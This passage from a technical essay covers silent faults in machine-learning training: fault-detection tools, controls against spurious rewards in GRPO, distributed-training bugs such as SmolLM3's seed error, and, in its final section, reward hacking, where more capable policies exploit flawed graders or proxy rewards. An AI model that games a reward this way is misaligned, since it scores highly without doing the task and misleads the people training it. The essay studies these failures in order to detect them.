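The second function tests whether the model processes each example independently. It replaces the first example with a copy of the second, and the outputs for all the others should stay the same. Programs that pack several short texts into one long sequence need the same test for the texts within a sequence. The test has to compare the model's outputs, not the advantages, because GRPO deliberately calculates each answer's advantage by comparing it with the others in its group.

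The one-batch test trains the network repeatedly on the same small batch. A large network can memorise a few examples, so the loss should fall close to zero. If it doesn't, the learning rate may be zero or the gradient may be broken. But the test passes whenever the loop can lower the loss it computes, so it doesn't catch a reversed reward, which is as easy to optimise as a correct one.

### What torchtest2 detects

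Programmers have long shared these checks as advice, and some have built them into software libraries. The older libraries that Gwardys reviews cover four checks and alter the model they test. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) presented a more thorough tool, TheDeepChecker, which checks a program before, during and after training. They tested it on artificial faults and on 20 real faulty programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. It detected unstable training more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger and covered more kinds of bug.

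Gwardys's torchtest2 needs only a model and a batch. One call runs 18 checks, typically in about a second, and then restores the model to its earlier state. Gwardys tested it by planting 17 kinds of fault in working models. The tool had been adjusted on 103 models, so Gwardys froze it and chose 191 models from other families before running anything on them. Planting faults in these 191 models produced 2,561 faulty versions. A tool got credit only if it flagged the faulty version and passed the original.

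| Tool | Planted faults detected | Healthy models failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Training monitor | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest, a library from 2019 | 40% | 24% |
| Fitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Smoke test | 0% | 0% |

The smoke test checks that one training step runs and gives a finite loss. The monitor watches 100 steps for symptoms such as exploding gradients. Gwardys wrote the monitor from published descriptions and set its thresholds, so its 48% score is not the score of any released product.

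The averages hide large differences between faults. These are the detection rates for some of them on the unseen models:

| Planted fault | torchtest2 | Monitor | Fitting one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning rate is zero | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| The optimiser lacks the last layer | 94% | 87% | 2% |
| A layer that should stay fixed still trains | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| The model ignores the mask that hides padding | 84% | 0% | 0% |
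| The model mixes examples in a batch | 61% | 2% | 0% |
| Starting weights are ten times too large | 16% | 29% | 0% |
| Dropout stays on after training | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Fitting one batch misses most of these faults because the loss still falls. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random during training. torchtest2's detection rate for the dropout fault is 0% because it gives a warning instead of a failure when the programmer might have intended the behaviour. Counting new warnings as detections raises its rate to 70% for the dropout fault and 90% for all faults.

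With one random seed, 11 of the 191 healthy models failed, and with three seeds 14 failed at least once. Gwardys judged eight of the 14 to be true findings, five to be false alarms and one to be a side effect of shrinking the model for the test. The true findings included three models whose output did not depend on the padding mask, so filler tokens changed their predictions. One cause of false alarms was a training method that skips layers at random, which left the skipped layers without a gradient on that pass.

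Warnings were more common than failures, and torchtest2 gave one or the other for 23% of the healthy models. Gwardys suggests comparing each report with the previous one, since a warning that appears after a code change is more informative than one that was always there. A team that writes its own checks should also try them on working models first. An early version of torchtest2 passed its own tests and a trial on randomly generated networks, yet it failed 21 of about 100 healthy models before repairs reduced that number to four.

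One of those four failures was a real fault in timm, a widely used public library of image models. Its GCViT model divides each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. With two images, the windows came in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code supplied the summaries in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, so some windows received the summary of the wrong image. An image's scores changed by up to 0.01 depending on which other images were in the batch, and the average score had a magnitude of 0.21. In a similar model without the fault, the change was at most 0.0000001. The fault would not have shown in a curve of loss or accuracy, and replacing one function call fixed it.

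### Why planted faults flatter a tool

Gwardys also examined accidental faults, using 28 PyTorch cases that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow. Of these, 13 crashed, 6 were questions rather than bugs, and 9 were silent. A tool that tests a model on one batch could detect only 3 of the 9 silent faults. The ones it would miss included a program that shuffled inputs and labels separately and one that never reset its running total of the loss. As mentioned in the first section, such a tool could detect only 3 of 18 published silent training errors. Those 18 came from research on TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from correct runs, and many were in compilers, hardware or communication between machines.

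Together, the two collections contain 27 silent faults, of which 6 (22%) were within the scope of torchtest2's checks. Gwardys recreated five of the six, and torchtest2 flagged all five, three of them only with a warning. The tool therefore works well on the faults it covers, but it doesn't cover most of the faults in these collections.

Tests with planted faults don't reveal this limitation because the person who plants the faults decides where they go. Gwardys put all 17 kinds in the model, its inputs, its loss or its optimiser, and listed the checks designed to catch each one. The 78% also depends on the mix of faults, because each kind counts once for every model it can be planted in, however rarely programmers make it. If 22% of all silent faults are within torchtest2's reach and it catches 78% of those, it catches about 17% of all silent faults. That estimate is rough because it rests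 on 27 cases from two collections that weren't assembled to be representative.

The problem remains when the planted faults imitate real ones. Gwardys, who created torchtest2, wrote 20 small programs with typical mistakes to test it. The tool flagged all 20, while fitting one batch flagged 6. Gwardys acknowledges the bias in choosing the mistakes used to test one's own tool. Neither set of planted faults included a wrong objective. In the running example, a length penalty with the wrong sign would pass all five checks above.

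### A ladder of staged runs

A staged run is a series of increasingly large training runs, each of which must pass a check before the next starts. The plan for the running example might have three stages. Even a short run can be full width, which means that each layer holds as many values per token as in the main run.

| Rung | Measure | Read | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of the real code | k, gradient size, rewards | 20 episodes with the exact text the grader received | k is 0 before the first update and not afterwards; no undefined values; five rewards match hand calculations |
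| 300 steps of a small model, five seeds | Correctness, length and k separately, on 500 new questions | 20 random episodes and the 20 with the highest reward | Correctness rises by at least 10 points in every seed and beats the control runs |
| 100 steps at full width | The same, plus the size of each layer's output | The same, plus the longest answers | Correctness rises; layer outputs stay within twice their size in the small model |

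The rule for k catches the wiring error from the first section, in which the KL penalty vanishes and k stays at 0. It needs a small tolerance because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them may round probabilities differently. Like the one-update test, it applies only once the learning rate has risen above zero.

The second rung records the terms separately because the total, R, can hide a failure. If the average answer shrinks from 800 tokens to 400, R rises by 0.40. If the share of correct answers also falls by 30 percentage points, R still rises by 0.10 overall. A plot of R alone would show steady progress while the policy learned to give shorter answers that were more often wrong.

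Reading random episodes shows what the policy usually does, and reading 20 gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects at least 14% of episodes. The episodes with the highest reward show the behavior that training is likely to reinforce. If one contains an answer that nobody on the team would have rewarded, training will probably produce more like it.

The team should write the pass rules before it sees the curves. If it records five measures that are each equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least one will rise 97% of the time, and someone can usually think of a reason why that measure matters most. The threshold also has to exceed the noise. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, two independent measurements can differ by about 6 points through chance alone, which is why the rule above sets the threshold at 10.

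### Rising scores under random rewards

Even a large improvement on a benchmark does not show that the reward works. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, and tested it on the MATH-500 problem set. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards based on incorrect answers, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 with rewards for format. A team whose grader returned random rewards could have concluded from the benchmark that training was going well. The spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

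Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the gain needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute it to the cap on the probability ratio in GRPO. With a cap of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.5 to more than 0.6 in one batch brings no further benefit. For a token that starts at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, so it never applies, because a probability can't exceed 1. In their account, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and its answers tend to be better when it reasons this way. Under spurious rewards, it did so over 90% of the time, up from 65%.

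The model may also have memorised the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none of the problems. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have already been trained on. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also gives memorised answers as the explanation and tries to locate the layers that retrieve them. However, it treats every question whose answer changes from wrong to right during training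 as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. When they removed the cap, accuracy under random rewards often still improved. When they kept it, the cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also found gains in QwQ-32B and in a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's output, although MATH-500 problems had probably also leaked into the models that version was derived from. A smaller Qwen-Math model had similar exposure to the test but did not gain in the same way.

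Chen and colleagues propose that strong models lose less when rewards are random. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, rewarding answers by coin flip removes an average of n(G − n)/G from the signal that favours correct answers. With 16 answers, that is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect grader would supply a signal of n(G − n)/G, so coin flips leave an average signal of zero. The formula explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but it doesn't explain why they improve it.

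Leaked answers do not fully explain why random rewards can raise accuracy, according to the latest study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its development on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version, saved early in the stage when its developers added selected high-quality data, started at 13.5% accuracy. Eight runs with random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, and four reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

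Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised the accuracy of a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. This suggests that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has, if the prompt indicates which ability to use. Across twelve versions from that stage, however, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

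Some published gains were probably smaller than they looked because researchers had not tested the starting model properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao's team. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its official or independently measured score. In quite a few, the trained model scored worse than the starting model did under a proper test. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that changing only the default prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4%.

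### Control runs that test the reward

A team doesn't have to settle this dispute before it trains. Each explanation suggests a control that would expose the false gain:

| Possible cause of a rising score | Control |
|---|---|
| The model learned the test's answer format | The untrained model with its best prompt and settings |
| Training strengthened an existing habit, whatever the reward | The same run with random rewards |
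| The model recalled answers it had seen | New problems, generated after the model's release |
| Some other part of the reward caused the gain | The same run with correctness reversed |

A training run with random rewards is the most direct test of whether the grader's information matters. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, the real reward produced a gain of 29.1 points and the random reward 21.4, a difference of 7.7 points. *Spurious Rewards* recommends, in its conference summary, using random-reward baselines as diagnostic controls and testing on several model families.

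In the running example, the control should randomise only c and keep the length and KL penalties, so that the comparison doesn't also measure the effect of removing them. Mao and colleagues prove that coin flips made independently of the answers carry no information about which ones are correct, but coin flips can still make the control too strong. If the policy answers 2% of hard questions correctly, 72% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, and in those groups c has no effect on the update. Coin flips would give almost every group a mixture of ones and zeros, so c would affect the update in almost every group. Shuffling the real values of c within each group keeps the mixture realistic, but it reveals how many answers were correct.

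One control run is not enough. If half of all random-reward runs produce a large gain, as four of Mao's eight did, a single run will miss the effect half the time, while five runs will all miss it about 3% of the time. A team should therefore compare the real and random rewards on the same five seeds and require the real reward to outperform the random one on every seed.

The reversed run replaces c with 1 − c. If the reward steers the policy, correctness should rise in the normal run and fall in the reversed one. If it rises by similar amounts in both, the grader's verdict may not be affecting the update. If it falls in the normal run and rises in the reversed one, the real reward has the wrong sign. The team should reverse only a term such as c, never a reward that singles out dangerous text. It should also use a small model and delete the weights afterwards.

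These controls show whether the reward's information changes the policy in the intended direction on the questions tested, but not whether the reward has the right weights. If L were measured in characters instead of tokens, correctness might still rise further than under random rewards even though the policy had stopped attempting every question that needs a long answer. Detecting this would require separate records of answer length and of accuracy on hard questions.

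### What a small run predicts about a large one

A small run predicts well only what stays the same as the model grows, and the learning rate usually doesn't. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n inputs of about size 1, each multiplied by a weight. In its first steps Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. On the example that produced the gradient, all these small changes push the sum in the same direction, so the unit's output changes by about

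Δ = η × n

With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and n = 256 inputs to a layer, the output changes by 0.26. With n = 4,096 it changes by 4.1, sixteen times as much, so a learning rate that worked in the small model may make the large one unstable. Dividing η by 16 restores the original change. This rule does not apply to the layer that turns tokens into numbers, because that layer selects one set of weights for each token without summing over inputs.

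A coordinate check tests whether the code applies such rules correctly. The team trains the model for a few steps at several widths, such as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and records the typical size of the values in each layer's output. These sizes should stay roughly constant as the width grows. If one layer's values double whenever the width doubles, the code probably failed to scale that layer's learning rate. If the values instead shrink towards zero, the layer may have almost no effect in the large model. Constant sizes show that the model behaves similarly across widths in the first steps, but not that the learning rate is good or that training will stay stable later.

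A short run can also end before a problem appears. Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model mentioned above without the cap on the probability ratio. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. The run would have passed a 100-step test based on accuracy alone, though a record of gradient size might have given some warning.

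A model's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much it will improve. In Mao and colleagues' study, two versions of OLMo-2 started at 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but under the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Improvement also depends on the task. At one point in its development, OLMo-2 reached 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. If a small model fails to improve, the team should therefore try an easier task before concluding that the reward or the training loop is broken.

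Results from random-reward controls on a small model may not hold for a larger one either. In Mao and colleagues' tests, correct rewards improved SmolLM2-1.7B substantially, while random rewards did little. A team that ran its controls only on such a model could conclude that its benchmark scores rise only when the reward is correct. The larger OLMo-3 7B also responded to correct rewards first, but random rewards produced large gains in its later versions. Teams should therefore run the controls on the full-width rung as well, using the same starting weights as the main run.

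## Faults that appear only in large distributed runs

Code that passes every check on one GPU can still compute a different objective on a thousand. A large run needs extra code to divide the work and recombine the results, and that code does nothing on a single device.

Large runs usually combine several ways of dividing the work. Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Tensor parallelism cuts each large weight matrix into pieces, called shards, and puts them on different GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers.

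### How splitting a batch changes the objective

Under data parallelism, each GPU computes a loss and a gradient on its own part of the batch, and the software then averages the gradients. If each GPU divides its loss by its own number of tokens, the result is an average of averages, the same mistake as in the gradient-accumulation error. Suppose two GPUs hold answers of different lengths:

| | Tokens that count | Total loss | Mean loss |
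|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.00 |
| GPU 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.00 |
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1.25 |

Averaging the mean loss from each GPU can give the wrong result when the GPUs hold different numbers of tokens. For example, GPU 1 might have a mean loss of 2.00, while GPU 2 has three times as many tokens and a mean loss of 1.00. Averaging the two means gives 1.50 instead of 1.25 because each token on GPU 1 has three times the weight of a token on GPU 2. A test on one GPU cannot show the fault. A test on two GPUs also misses it if both hold the same number of tokens, which is common when software packs text into sequences of fixed length.

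To get the true mean, each GPU has to divide by the token count of the whole batch. If the software then averages over M GPUs, it divides by M a second time, so the code has to multiply by M first:

loss on GPU i = M × Sᵢ / N

Here Sᵢ is the total loss on GPU i and N is the number of tokens in the whole batch. In the example, the losses on the two GPUs are 1.00 and 1.50, which average to 1.25. Leaving out M makes the gradient M times too small, which changes nothing on one GPU. Even on many GPUs, the loss curve may look normal, because the size of Adam's steps barely depends on that of the gradient. The missing factor matters when it affects only one term of the loss. For example, if the loss includes the KL penalty and only that term lacks M, a run on 1,000 GPUs trains with a β of 0.00005 instead of 0.05. *TTrace* lists two cases of wrong loss scaling among the silent bugs it examined in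 NVIDIA's training software, one of them under data parallelism.

Splitting can also corrupt the advantages in GRPO. Suppose the software sends answers A and B of the running example to one GPU and C and D to another, and each GPU computes the group's mean and standard deviation from only its own two answers.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage within the whole group | Advantage within each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
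| A (correct) | 0.70 | 1.36 | 1 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | 0.39 | −1 |
| C (wrong) | −0.20 | −0.39 | 1 |
| D (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.36 | −1 |

Training now discourages the correct answer B and encourages the wrong answer C, although the reward function scored all four answers correctly.

### Random seeds and rounding

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program draws. A run on one GPU has only one sequence, but in a distributed run each GPU draws its own. Full copies of the model must start with identical weights, while shards of the same matrix must start with different ones. A line of code that sets the same seed on every GPU keeps the copies identical but wrongly gives the shards identical weights too.

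Rounding also depends on how the software splits a sum. The 16-bit format bfloat16 (BF16), common in training, cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A GPU that adds a thousand ones in sequence therefore gets 256, while ten GPUs that each add a hundred ones and then combine their totals get exactly 1,000. Training code usually adds long sums in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller but does not remove them. Two correct programs can still produce slightly different gradients, so a test that requires exact equality will reject correct code.

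### Rare faults become routine

Other faults have nothing to do with how the work is split and are simply too rare for a small trial. Call one training step on one GPU a device-step, and suppose a fault occurs with probability 0.00001 in each. A trial on 8 GPUs for 1,000 steps has 8,000 device-steps, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^8,000 ≈ 8%

A main run on 10,000 GPUs for 100,000 steps has a billion device-steps. A fault that occurs on average once per 100,000 device-steps is therefore expected about 10,000 times, and at least one GPU has it in about 10% of the steps. Averaging over 10,000 GPUs makes an ordinary error on one GPU negligible, but a value a million times too large still dominates the average.

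The trial would need about 300,000 device-steps, or 37,500 steps on 8 GPUs, to have a 95% chance of exposing this fault. This estimate holds only if the trial reproduces the conditions of the main run.

### SmolLM3: a restart after a trillion tokens

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Its report *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team tested its choices in trial runs of 100 billion tokens before the main run, which was to use 11 trillion.

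Training speed fell sharply within hours of the launch. Overloaded storage was part of the cause, but the drops continued after the team moved the data. The team reproduced them on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The drops shrank when the team reduced the planned number of steps from about 3 million to 32,000, because the program that supplied the data was building an index that grew with that number. The fault depended on the planned length of the run and occurred on a single machine, so a trial configured with the real step count and stopped early could have exposed it.

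The more expensive fault gave no such sign. After a restart, the model trained for two days with falling loss and rising benchmark scores. At about a trillion tokens, the team compared it with saved versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a similar recipe. The larger model was doing worse than the smaller one had at the same point in training, despite better data.

SmolLM2 fit on one GPU, while SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism across two. To test the effect of this difference, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, keeping everything else the same. The loss was consistently higher with tensor parallelism. By comparing the two versions' weights, they traced the problem to both GPUs in each pair using the same random seed. The team fixed this by adding each GPU's position in the pair to the seed.

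The fault probably reduced the model's capacity. If two halves of a layer start as exact copies, receive the same input and pass their results on through equal weights, they also receive equal gradients, so training never makes them differ. The layer then has only the capacity of a layer half its size. Hugging Face reports only that the shards' weights were correlated, but this explanation would be consistent with a larger model performing like a smaller one.

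The team found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the poor scores, then restarted the run. The restart discarded a trillion tokens of training, or roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. Comparing two data mixtures in a trial reveals little about a fault that affects both. The earlier trials of the 3-billion-weight model had also used tensor parallelism, so every version compared had the same fault and their ranking looked reasonable.

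### GPT-4.5: a rare fault in addition

OpenAI's team ran into a much rarer fault while training GPT-4.5. According to the Japanese company Timewell, the fault was in `torch.sum`, the PyTorch function that adds up numbers. It made the function access the wrong part of memory, but only with certain data and paths through the code. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, writes that the fault caused silent errors in the results and took a lot of work to isolate.

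Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives a figure for the cost. In a recorded discussion of the project, OpenAI's own staff described crashes once every hundred or every thousand steps, which a team could easily dismiss. They also said the run used custom code for most operations and fell back on PyTorch's standard functions in unusual cases. This suggests that the fault caused some visible errors but was hard to trace because they were rare.

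If a run on 10,000 GPUs crashes once every thousand steps, it crashes once per 10 million device-steps, and the 8,000-device-step trial above would have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the crash. A rare crash can also be the only visible sign of a fault that at other times corrupts results without stopping the run.

### The compiler that reused an old result

`torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, rewrites a model's code to run faster. Developers use it because large runs are expensive, so it may be on in the main run but off in small tests. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models return wrong results without raising an error. One of them kept an OLMo model from converging.

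In another case, a small model stored the numbers 2 to 7 and was supposed to return the next one on each call, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. To save time, the compiler reuses earlier translations when it detects no relevant change. Here it failed to track the model's counter and reused an outdated translation from the fifth call onwards. A test of four calls would have passed.

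Li and colleagues tried five automatic compiler-testing tools on a set of these bugs, and together the tools found 33.8%. Most such tools compile a model once and check its output, so they miss bugs that appear only after repeated calls. The researchers' own tool, which modifies existing tests to imitate the patterns of past bugs, found 23 new ones, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed. A training team can take the simpler precaution of running the compiled and uncompiled versions side by side for many steps, with changing inputs, and comparing the results at each step.

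### How many reported bugs are silent

The share of silent bugs varies with how researchers collected them:

| Collection | Share with wrong results and no crash |
|---|---|
| 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, cited by Wen and colleagues | 24.3% |
| 575 bugs in older deep-learning compilers, cited by Li and colleagues | 26.3% |
| 138 high-priority reports about PyTorch's compiler (Li and colleagues) | 41.3% |
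| 61 problems in training newly released models (Wen and colleagues) | 52% |

The first three rows come from reported bugs, while the last comes from a deliberate search with trusted references. People report crashes more readily than slightly wrong results, so collections of reports probably understate the share of silent bugs.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of distributed frameworks, classified 849 issues from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks for training on many GPUs. It found that 45.1% of the symptoms were unique to distributed frameworks, most often failed setups, memory problems and unexpected performance. However, it left out issues that developers had resolved by changing the framework's own code, which would remove most cases in which the framework averaged or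 scaled something incorrectly. The study is therefore a better guide to the problems users can fix themselves.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) instead examined 308 resolved bugs in the same three frameworks. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behaviour and failed builds. It also found that complex bugs were hard to diagnose because they were expensive to reproduce and their symptoms often appeared far from the cause.

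### When the generator and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, the program that generates answers, such as vLLM, is usually separate from the one that trains the model on them. Their low-level code differs, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights.

Suppose the script that computes k in the running example takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generator and the original model's from the trainer. If the generator's values are too high by an average of 0.01 per token, or about 1% in probability, the error adds 6 to k over the 600 tokens of answer B. This raises the penalty by 0.30, so the reward drops from 0.20 to −0.10.

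Generators also have silent errors. *Ekka* (2026), a tool for diagnosing them, draws on 70 reported issues in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of the issues, was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. Bugs in specialised GPU code caused 24.5% of the issues. In reinforcement learning, such an error degrades the answers that the policy learns from, and a team may blame the reward.

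Copying weights between the two programs can also go wrong. Verma lists a failure in which the generator produces gibberish after a copy, which anyone who reads the output will notice. In another, the two programs share GPUs, the generator is in sleep mode while the trainer runs, and the policy silently fails to learn.

A team can test for both kinds of mismatch by having the trainer recompute the log-probabilities of answers the generator has just produced. Before the first update, the average difference per token between the two sets of values should be close to zero. The team should repeat the comparison after several updates, because a failure to copy the trainer's weights to the generator has no effect until those weights change. The test should include long answers, since small differences add up over their length.

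### Comparing one device with many

Differential testing runs the same calculation in two ways and compares the results. It suits distributed code because a run on one GPU can supply the expected result without anyone having to work it out by hand. *TTrace* does this for a single training step. It gives both versions the same weights and data, records the values that enter and leave each part of the model, and reassembles the pieces from the different GPUs. It then computes the relative error of each result,

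‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the one-GPU result, B is the distributed one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The tolerance has to lie above normal rounding error and below the effect of a real fault. To set it, *TTrace* runs the one-GPU version a second time with its input changed by about one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding error at each layer, which determines the tolerance. A theoretical analysis supports the method and shows that rounding error in the output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In the cases shown, rounding produced relative errors of about one BF16 rounding step, while the bugs produced errors about 100 times as large.

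One bug made the software look up the wrong numbers for some tokens when it used tensor parallelism. The loss curves of the correct and faulty runs took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. *TTrace* detected the bug in 54 seconds. To locate a fault, it gives every part of the model fresh, matching inputs, so an error in one part cannot spread to the next. It detected all 11 known bugs that its developers had reproduced, and 3 new ones that NVIDIA confirmed.

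Wen and colleagues set the tolerance differently. For each group of layers, they measure two sources of noise: the difference between two identical runs, and the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the reference. The limit is four times the larger difference, so differences of 0.3% and 0.8% give a limit of 3.2%. The table applies this limit to three faults, assuming for the last two that the two GPUs' mean gradients are equally large and at right angles.

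| Fault | Relative error of the gradient | Result at a limit of 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs sum a gradient twice | 700% | Caught |
| Average of averages, with 1,000 and 3,000 tokens | 45% | Caught |
| Average of averages, with 1,000 and 1,010 tokens | 0.5% | Missed |

The last two rows show the same bug. The test misses it when the GPUs hold almost equal numbers of tokens, so a test batch should put short answers on one GPU and long ones on another. Tightening the limit to 0.5% would make correct code fail, because noise alone reaches 0.8%.

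A large model may not fit on one GPU, which rules out a simple reference run to compare with the distributed one. Wen and colleagues keep only enough of the first layers to include every type of layer, and run the reference on an ordinary processor. This cannot show faults that appear only at the model's full depth. The reference also has to be independent, because a bug in shared code will affect both results equally and the comparison will not reveal it.

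*TTrace* would probably have missed the SmolLM3 seed error because it gives both versions identical starting weights, which would overwrite the faulty ones before the comparison began. That fault needs a separate test, which can check that no two randomly initialised shards of a matrix start with the same values.

### Faults that a test before the run cannot reach

A differential test can find a mistake in the code, but hardware may fail after the test has passed. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the developers of Google's Gemini that such events could affect training at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks. If the rate is proportional to the number of chips, a two-day trial on 1% of them would have only a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of encountering one.

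Flipping one bit in the exponent of a BF16 number, which sets the number's scale, can turn a gradient of 0.00001 into 0.66. An error this large may show up in the loss, but smaller ones can do more lasting harm. Xia and colleagues inserted errors into different parts of two small language models during training. Errors in most parts of the forward calculation caused a visible jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the values that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

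The proposed remedy is to calculate the queries and keys twice throughout training and compare the results, with checks that need less computation elsewhere. On models of up to about a billion weights, these checks increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. The method assumes that errors are temporary. A chip with a permanent defect could return the same wrong result both times, and the comparison would miss it.

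Other faults appear only after a run has been going for a while. Verma lists a memory leak that ends a run after roughly 100 steps. Wen and colleagues run the full recipe for 100 steps on each type of data to look for memory pressure and for errors that build up between GPUs, but this check can't catch faults that start later.

Some faults that appear late in a run depend on a stored number, so a team can reproduce them early by changing that number. Suppose a program counts training tokens in a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. At 4 million tokens per step, the counter overflows at step 537, so a 100-step trial would miss the fault. Starting the trial with the counter just below its limit would expose it in one step. A team cannot use this method to trigger a slow memory leak or the failure of a chip that degrades after three weeks, and can find such faults only by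 continuing to check during the run.

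## Reward errors that only capable models exploit

A small run can mislead even when the same code runs at every scale. The reward may contain a flaw from the first step, but a weak policy never produces the output that would exploit it. A more capable policy does produce that output and earns a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then makes the behaviour more common.

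### Why a weak policy misses the flaw

Best-of-N selection shows the effect without any training. A model writes N answers, and the grader picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the grader gives one output in 10,000 a perfect score of 1 although it is worthless. It scores all other outputs correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.

| N | Chance of picking a worthless output | Average score from the grader | Average true score |
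|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The grader's score rises with N throughout the table, while the true score peaks at around N = 100 and then collapses. A trial that stopped at 100 samples would have shown almost no difference between the two scores.

In this example the flaw's frequency is fixed and only the amount of search changes, but a more capable policy also raises the frequency. Suppose an exploit takes five steps that must all succeed. A policy that manages each step 10% of the time completes the exploit once in 100,000 episodes, so a trial of 10,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of showing it. At 50% per step, the exploit appears in 3% of episodes, and at 90% it appears in 59%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore make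 a very rare exploit routine.

The KL penalty in the running example offers little protection against exploits. On a question the policy cannot solve, an exploit that makes the grader return c = 1 gains a full point. With β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the exploit's original probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, relative to a failed answer of the same length. An exploit that the original model would write once in 10,000 answers would make up more than 99.99% of the best policy's answers.

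### Larger policies with lower true reward

Earlier researchers had described many cases of reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically studied how it depends on capability. They built nine faulty rewards, called proxies, in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on a proxy and then measured its performance on the true reward.

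| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell as models grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
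| Pandemic | No term for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

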